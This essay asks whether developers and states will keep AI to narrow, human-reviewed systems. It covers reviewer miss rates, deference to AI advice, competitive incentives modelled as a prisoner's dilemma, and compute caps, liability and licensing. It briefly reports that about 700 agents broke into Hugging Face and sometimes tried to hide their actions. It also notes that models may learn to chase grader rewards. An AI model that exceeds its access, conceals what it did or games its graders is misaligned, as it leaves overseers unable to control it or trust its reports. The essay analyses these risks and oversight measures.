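Most designs will come without a proof, so people will have to rely on their own judgment, however long that takes. Suppose AI services produce 100,000 designs and one in 1,000 has a dangerous flaw. Reviewers who catch 95% of the 100 flawed designs will let five through.

A second reviewer helps a great deal if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but if a flaw is subtle enough for one expert to miss, another will often miss it too.

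| Who reviews each design | Flawed designs that get through, on average |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 95% | 5 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 95%, independently | 0.25 |
| Two reviewers, where the second catches only a fifth of what the first misses | 4 |
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 30 |

The bottom row may be more realistic than the top one, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a type of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They were not experts, but the flaws here are ten times rarer than the rarest objects in that study.

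The harm from five flawed designs depends on what they are. Five enzymes that fall apart in acid would waste five batches. If a single flawed design could kill thousands of people, a reasonable target might be a one-in-100 chance that any gets through. To meet that target, reviewers would have to catch about 99.99% of the flaws.

Reviewers may also defer to the system that made the design. The dermatology physicians gave up right answers fairly rarely after seeing an AI's advice, but the effect can be much larger. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and about 45%, but still got most of the misleading cases wrong.

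AI can help reviewers as well as mislead them. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a system for running programs and proving that they ran correctly. Over six months, the company's AI agents built analysis tools and a Lean model of the system. The tools found flaws, including one that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money.

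Anthropic has tried this on a much larger scale, using its Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly at outside security companies, had carefully assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6%. So the warnings were worth reading, but the figure doesn't show how many flaws the model missed, which determines how many dangerous designs get through.

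AI also finds flaws faster than people fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers of open-source software and knew of only 629 that had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). Some maintainers may have fixed others without telling the company.

An AI checker may also be fooled by the same designs as the people it helps. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. If a judge caught three quarters of what the human reviewers missed, about one of the five dangerous designs would remain undetected. The improvement would be smaller if the judge and the designer shared much of their training.

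All this applies to general agents too if people review their work. In this example, an unreviewed agent would do better than the reviewed services only if fewer than one in 20,000 of its designs were dangerously flawed. A very capable agent might achieve that. But to show it with 95% confidence, people would have to be able to recognise dangerous flaws, and they would have to examine about 60,000 of the agent's designs without finding any.

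## Whether developers and states would keep to the bounded route

The bounded route protects people only if developers and governments stay on it when they could gain by leaving. Careful review takes time, and competitors may skip it. If the chemist's company needs three months to approve an enzyme and a rival lets an agent approve its own within a week, her company may lose the contract even though its enzymes are safer.

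### Buyers want results

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that developers and states won't keep to the bounded route. People use Google Maps to reach a destination, and would rather get there without driving. An investor would rather have a profit than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. A product that only advises leaves the customer with work to do, so a product that does the work should outsell it.

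By Amdahl's law, the people left in a process hold it back more as the software improves. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm might do better to replace a human overseer with a program that makes worse decisions much sooner. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen isn't surprised by the loss, because no profitable firm in that business could afford enough human overseers to step in quickly.

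Militaries face similar pressure. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Branwen sees signs that the workload was leading those it had to approve decisions without properly checking them. The US military had insisted that a person would always remain in the loop, but by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people would review only afterwards. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to remain.

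The demand for results is a strong argument against tools that only give advice, but a weaker one against the bounded route as a whole, because narrow systems can deliver results too. A robotaxi can only drive, but it still takes its passenger home, and Drexler's services would carry out work as well as plan it. The demand for results therefore favours autonomy more than generality. Generality probably sells because customers would rather learn to use one product than twenty.

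### Why controllable systems might sell better

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect commercial pressure to favour keeping AI under human control. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and persuading organisations to adopt those products, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

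Adoption tends to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital that let an unreliable agent prescribe drugs could face lawsuits, a regulatory investigation and a loss of patients, so it has selfish reasons to buy an agent it can control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They count monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs as control, so a person doesn't have to approve every step. An agent with the right restrictions could therefore satisfy both the hospital and Branwen's impatient customers.

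Robotaxis fit well with the argument that developers have a commercial reason to keep their systems safe. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

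But a road accident happens in public, and a court can usually work out whose car was involved. Liability gives a company much less reason for caution if the harm will appear years later, or if a disaster would destroy the company along with its victims. It also does little about agents that a company uses only internally. An explosive improvement in AI would probably start inside a developer that lets agents run its research, and such a developer has no customer to complain about the agents and may have no regulator to satisfy.

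Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced STABL, a research organisation that will study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly and will set the pace of those effects. They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it. In their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers leading agents had written. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly, and on open-ended ones.

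If they are right, slow institutions will give people time to keep control. However, they don't want all the delays to last. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want researchers to ask how to speed up drug testing, for instance with computer simulations. Removing each delay will bring benefits sooner, but it will also remove one of the things slowing down autonomous systems.

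Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, than on restricting access to such models. This challenges Aguirre's proposed limit, which works only if almost nobody builds the systems it forbids. Even if cautious buying could lead most hospitals to use controllable AI, it might not stop the least cautious developer from building a forbidden system.

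### When each developer gains by leaving

Developers might leave the bounded route even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a year while both build bounded systems. A company that switches to general agents takes 5 from a rival that stays. Each company that switches also creates a risk of disaster, which costs both companies an average of 2 each.

| | B stays | B leaves |
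|---|---|---|
| A stays | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 13 |
| A leaves | A gets 13, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

If B stays, A gets 13 by leaving and 10 by staying. If B leaves, A gets 6 by leaving and 3 by staying. Whatever B does, A does better by leaving, and the same is true of B. So both leave and get 6 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had stayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

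In this example, if *m* is the amount a company takes from its rival by leaving, and *r* is what the extra risk costs that company, leaving pays whenever

*m* > *r*.

The formula leaves out harm to everyone but A, so a risk that would do the world 1,000 units of harm won't keep A on the bounded route if A's own share of that harm is 2.

A smaller performance gap can remove the incentive to leave the bounded route, without any enforcement. If bounded systems were nearly as good as general ones, the only company to leave might take just 1 from its rival. It would then get 10 + 1 − 2 = 9, so it would stay. Better specialised tools could therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, even if they never quite caught up with general systems.

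A change in beliefs could have the same effect. Aguirre warns that the racers will lose power to superintelligence, which would make *r* larger than *m* even for the winner. A developer that believed him would keep to the bounded route out of self-interest. But developers disagree about the risk, and one that puts *r* at 1 would still leave.

Penalties can also work if violators expect to pay them, and they can be much smaller when inspectors catch more violations. In the original table, a company gains 3 by leaving the bounded route, so a penalty slightly above 3 is enough if inspectors catch every violation. The penalty has to exceed 6 if they catch half, and 30 if they catch one in ten. A penalty of 30 equals three years of the company's earnings on the bounded route.

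Verification may help even without penalties, because the companies face the same choice every year. Suppose B stays until it discovers that A has left, and then leaves for good. A gains 3 a year until B finds out and loses 4 a year from then on. If B finds out after one year, A is worse off by the end of the second year. If B takes five years to find out, A stays ahead for almost four years after that.

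This protection fails if a short lead can become permanent. If A's agents made A's research much faster, B might never catch up, and A would have little reason to fear B's response. Governments have the same worry about each other, and for them *m* might include winning a war. A government that believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might leave the bounded route even if it thought the systems were very dangerous.

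### What companies have released

Companies are now selling agents to the public. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects.

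They compete with Muse, an agent from Meta. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, about one in 40, had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Some of them may not use Muse regularly, and the number doesn't measure how much they trust it to do. But it supports Branwen's view that many people want software to run their errands, and the uptake is quick for a technology whose effects Narayanan and Kapoor expected to take decades.

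OpenAI launched Dots about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents were involved and that they sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, called the incident "a warning shot" and urged AI companies to coordinate. Although the break-in wasn't a failure of a consumer product, it was very public and did not stop OpenAI from selling agents, which suggests that fear for its reputation restrains a company only weakly.

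In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for the industry to pace AI development. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wanted a slowdown too. These calls could be sincere even though their companies keep releasing stronger systems. In the table, a company that is getting 6 would prefer that both companies stay on the bounded route, which would give it 10, but if it returns to that route alone it gets 3.

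#### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Of the large developers, Microsoft has made one of the clearest public commitments to something like the bounded route. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Suleyman announced a team that would build systems for particular problems, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He hoped these systems would provide almost all the benefits of superintelligence without the uncontrollable risks. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability, and that Suleyman considered accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission".

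Suleyman's main example was medicine. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO had diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors managed about 20% at best and ordered more expensive tests. MAI-DxO works by coordinating general language models, and it got its best result with OpenAI's o3, so only the task is narrow. Another of his examples, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, act and be productive, is hard to describe as specialised.

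The announcement also had a commercial purpose. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took it as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in the race to build AGI. The company has since released several general-purpose models. According to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026), in June 2026 it presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that testers preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that matched the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at coding.

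Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in an interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). His team builds Microsoft's own frontier models and tunes them for particular industries. In October Microsoft finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. In November Microsoft AI published *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

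Microsoft therefore specialises mostly at the end of development, when it adapts a general model to an industry. Drexler could accept this, but Mateusz could not, because a model tuned for hospitals may keep most of the abilities he wants developers to leave out.

Microsoft is also trying to bound how its models behave. Under a draft code of conduct from September, its AI must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat breaking the code as a failure, even if doing so completes a task. Microsoft invited comments for six weeks, and Suleyman told Reuters that the company would then use the code in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide models from 2027. Training a model on a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, particularly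 if it has learned to do whatever its graders reward.

The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises an agentic coding model, which Microsoft has built into its programming products. The company has drifted towards the products its competitors sell, though this does not show that it has abandoned human control. Suleyman foresaw the difficulty in 2025, when he described a "collective action problem" in which less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely.

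### Holding the line as costs fall

The main proposals for keeping developers on the bounded route all work best while general systems are expensive to build. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human proposes combining limits on computing power, strict liability and licensing.

#### Limits on computing

Aguirre would limit any one model to 10²⁷ calculations in training and 10²⁰ a second when running. Specialised models like AlphaFold need far less, so the cap would not affect most of them. Governments could enforce it more easily than a rule about what a model understands. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and manufacturers could design chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews permission to use them.

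But a cap on calculations limits ability less as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep getting about three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a cap set at a hundredth of the calculations a dangerous system needs today would keep developers from building it for only a little over four years.

Some developers would need less computing power than others to reach the same capability. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 outperformed the OpenAI model behind GPT-5.6 after training with a quarter of the computing power. Microsoft could therefore have trained the better model while staying well under a cap set just low enough to block OpenAI's.

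Regulators could lower the cap each year to keep up with better algorithms, but the cap would eventually restrict harmless systems, such as large weather models. Regulators would also have to monitor many more people, since more privately owned hardware could exceed a lower cap. Limits on computing can therefore provide a delay of some years, the length of which depends on how fast algorithms improve.

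#### Liability

Aguirre would make developers more liable as their systems combine more autonomy, generality and intelligence. For systems with a high level of all three, liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company. Developers of narrow tools would face much lighter rules. In the two-company example, these rules would raise *r* for a company that leaves the bounded route.

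Liability is a weak deterrent against disasters that cause more damage than a company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion builds an agent with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million, and it has an incentive to prevent only about a hundredth of the harm. Liability would also fail for a disaster that killed everybody, because no court would be left to award damages.

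Governments could require insurance, which would make developers pay for more of the risk in advance. Insurers might refuse to cover a trillion-dollar loss, which would amount to a ban. As costs fall, though, smaller companies with less to lose can build the same systems, and some will publish their models and go out of business before anything goes wrong. Aguirre also wants executives to be personally liable, which would deter some whose companies have few assets.

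#### Licences

A licence can stop a dangerous system before it harms anyone. In Aguirre's scheme, a system with low autonomy, generality and intelligence would need no approval, and requirements would rise for systems strong in more of the three. The developer of a system strong in all three would need approval before training it. Any system above the computing caps would stay illegal until countries agreed to raise them.

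The regulator then has to judge what a system will be able to do before anyone builds it. It also has to decide whether to license the model or the product, because a customer could turn a licensed chatbot into an agent. Aguirre's test for autonomy would let the regulator treat the chatbot as autonomous from the start, but if applied strictly, it would move almost every good chatbot into a higher category.

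Falling costs also mean more developers to supervise. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of obeying the rules, the chance that all of them obey is about 90% with two developers but only 36% with 20. A regulator can put inspectors inside five companies, but not inside 5,000, some of them in countries that never joined the scheme.

States pose a further problem because nobody licenses them. A government could restrict its companies while letting its army or intelligence services continue the restricted work in secret. An agreement between rivals would therefore need more than matching national laws. Each country would have to let the others inspect its data centres, which may hold military secrets, and the others would need some way to penalise violations.

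### What the public statements commit anyone to

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI.

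Signing the statement commits nobody to do or stop doing anything. The text doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree or how a government would detect a secret project. Its prohibition is narrower than Aguirre's because it lets developers build general agents around human level. A government could adopt it in full and still allow Dots, Muse and the agent that cleans the chemist's river.

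The Foresight Institute's tool AI scenario describes what governments and companies could gain by staying on the bounded route. This may help persuade them that the performance gap is smaller than they think. But the scenario is an imagined future, so it places no obligations on anyone and does not protect a company whose rival has already left that route.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, has signatories that could act on it, including six countries (France and Canada among them) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them). According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

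Those promises could provide some of the verification an agreement needs, since companies would hear about one another's accidents sooner. But a signatory can decide that testing isn't appropriate, and can build a general autonomous system without breaking these promises. Several of the most important competitors, including the United States, China, Google and Meta, didn't sign.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reports in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He wants independent oversight to back it, which could give governments more reliable information about each other than companies' own reports do, but he can't make any country take part. Even if countries meet his deadline, they will have to decide whether the framework restricts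 what developers build or only how they test it, and who will inspect the United States and China.
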